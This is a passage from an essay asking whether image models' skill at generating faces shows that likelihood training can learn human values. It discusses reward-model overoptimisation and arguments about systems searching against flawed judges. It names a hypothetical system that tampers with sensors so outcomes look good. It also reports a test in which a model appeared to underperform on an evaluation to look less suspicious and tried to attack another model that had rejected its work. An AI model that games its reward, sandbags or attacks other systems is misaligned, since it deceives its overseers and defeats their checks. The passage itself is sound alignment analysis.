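Another answer was that Soares's image already exists and looks normal. StyleGAN makes each face from a list of numbers drawn from bell curves centred on zero. The most probable list is therefore all zeros, and a participant in the discussion who tried it got an ordinary face. But the most probable list may not produce the most probable picture, because the generator stretches some regions of its input space and compresses others. Karczewski and colleagues searched for high-density pictures more directly and found blurs and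 cartoons. Also, a probable face is a typical one, which is different from a face that scores as high as possible for being facelike.

Someone could take a network that scores faces, such as a classifier or the part of a GAN that distinguishes real pictures from fakes, and search for the image with the highest score. The search would start from any picture and repeatedly change its pixels to raise the score. Several participants predicted that the result would be a monstrosity, though one admitted not having tried it. They were probably right, since Yang and colleagues' stress test visibly damaged a generator's pictures by pushing it hard towards better Inception-based scores.

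People may have the same weakness. An image designed to excite the brain's face detectors as strongly as possible could look grotesque, but people don't search for such images. A concept that fails at the extremes is dangerous only if something searches for those extremes, so the dispute depends on whether capable systems will.

### Why stronger systems might optimise

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that the success of image models at generating faces doesn't carry over to AI systems that people want to do better than humans. Generating faces shows that a network can imitate a collection of existing examples. There is no collection of superhuman plans to imitate, so developers would have to search for plans that score well, and they don't know how to build a score that stays reliable under such a search.

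They accept that some small errors are harmless. Let $U(s)$ be how good an outcome $s$ really is, and $\hat U(s)$ the system's estimate of it. If the estimate is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, then the outcome $\hat s$ that it ranks highest is almost as good as the true best, $s^*$:

$$U(\hat s)\ \ge\ \hat U(\hat s)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ \hat U(s^*)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ U(s^*)-2\varepsilon$$

This guarantee needs the error to be small everywhere, but a test on typical examples can show only that it is small on average. Jenner and Treutlein expect estimates that are nearly perfect in familiar cases and completely wrong in a few others. Their example is a system that tampers with cameras and other sensors so that everything looks fine. People would rate that outcome highly, but would reject it if they knew the truth.

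Suppose a reward model is accurate for all but one in a million of a generator's pictures, and it gives that rare picture the highest score. A developer who picks the best-scoring of 16 samples has about a 0.0016% chance of getting it, while one who uses the same reward model to pick from a million samples has a 63% chance. Tuning doesn't depend on drawing such a picture by chance, because each update moves the generator towards whatever the reward model overrates. This probably happened with FLUX.2-dev.

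Grace's defenders had a good answer to this too. A system could plan the way a guided diffusion model draws, with a generator that proposes realistic plans and a judge that steers it towards good ones. The generator would keep the search away from strange plans that the judge would rate wrongly. Developers could also retrain the judge whenever it made mistakes.

Preference tuning of image models gives this idea some support. Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its starting point, and Ban and colleagues improved their results by examining failures and building detectors for them. But staying close to familiar outputs also limits how far a system can improve on its examples, and this limit matters more when the task is to produce an unprecedented plan than when it is to produce a portrait.

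A realistic image can still be the wrong one. If someone asks for a happy person and gets a lifelike picture of a corpse, the generator has worked perfectly, but the model judging its images has failed. A milder failure occurred when researchers optimised images for HPS scores and most of the non-White people in them came to look White. Someone who saw only one of those pictures would notice nothing wrong with it.

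Ege Erdil and Ronny Fernandez raised a similar difficulty in a recorded conversation about Grace's essay. Fernandez liked the comparison with faces because it showed that a complicated concept isn't necessarily hard for a machine to learn. But both agreed that people can reliably judge almost any drawing of a face, but not every action in the world. Erdil added that nobody would care if a face generator produced one absurd face in a quadrillion attempts, whereas an equally rare mistake by a very powerful system could be a catastrophe.

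### Which version the image evidence supports

The evidence differs greatly between the four versions of the claim:

| Version of the claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or limits |
|---|---|---|
| The network learns the concept | Features learned without ratings predict attractiveness, and JiT's losses partly track how unnatural a face looks | The predictions miss most of the variation in ratings |
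| Samples resemble human data | Parti's FID roughly halved as the model grew | Voters still preferred real photographs when judging fidelity |
| Outputs follow what people want | Larger base models follow prompts better, and human ratings rise as validation loss falls | Voters still preferred tuned copies, and filtering had already shaped the base models |
| Outputs stay good under strong optimisation | Extra checks and more votes improve the results of tuning | High-density pictures are blurs or cartoons, and reward scores can rise while quality falls |

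Likelihood training is best at making samples resemble human data, which is also its objective. Whether those samples match people's preferences depends partly on what people want from an image. A good base model may satisfy someone who wants a plausible street photograph, but getting a striking one may require selection or tuning.

The failures under strong optimisation involved particular scores, so they don't prove that every score would fail. A better reward model might withstand much more optimisation, but likelihood training doesn't provide one by itself.

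### From taste in pictures to values in general

Image models are an unusually easy test of alignment because a person can judge a picture in a few seconds. If a system proposed a new tax policy, people might need ten years to see its effects, and could still disagree about whether it had worked.

Developers can also choose as many attractive images as they need, but no comparable collection shows how a society should run once machines are much more capable than people. Jenner and Treutlein think the training signal itself is an even harder problem, because a system that learned perfectly what people would approve of could still pursue outcomes that only look good to them.

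An ordinary image generator turns a prompt into a picture without planning what happens next, so it has no reason to deceive anyone. But tuning it on quick votes can still favour pictures that look good at first glance but leave out a requested object. If the same selection were applied to a system that can predict its evaluators' judgments, it might favour misleading reports over honest ones.

That risk is no longer only theoretical for language models. The Cosmos Institute essay describes tests of Anthropic's Mythos in which the model appeared to underperform on an evaluation to look less suspicious, and tried to attack another model that had rejected its work. The essay compares this to the way people cut corners under pressure, and argues that better supervision and incentives can help. Even if the model did learn this behaviour from people, it can still do a lot of damage in a system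 with more power than any one person, and image generators give us no experience of that.

Finally, an image has no effect until someone uses it. A user who dislikes it can delete it and try again, so a generator with a noticeable error rate can still be a good product. A system that acts in the world may not allow a second try. If it made a million decisions a day and one in a million was disastrous, we would expect about one disaster a day. Its actions could also change what people see and believe, and therefore the ratings that developers rely on to correct it.

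Success with pictures would be only weak evidence that likelihood training can match human values, but its failure with pictures is more informative. The training had billions of examples, and people could easily check its results, yet the images still fell noticeably short of what voters preferred. This counts against the most optimistic claim, that prediction alone will make a system do what people want.

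In one respect, though, human preferences may be harder to learn from pictures than from text. A photograph usually comes with no record of whether people liked it, and its caption mostly describes what it shows. Written language contains praise, blame, apologies and long arguments about what is right. A language model has to predict all of these, so it may learn more about human values than an image model learns about taste, but that wouldn't make its outputs safe to optimise.
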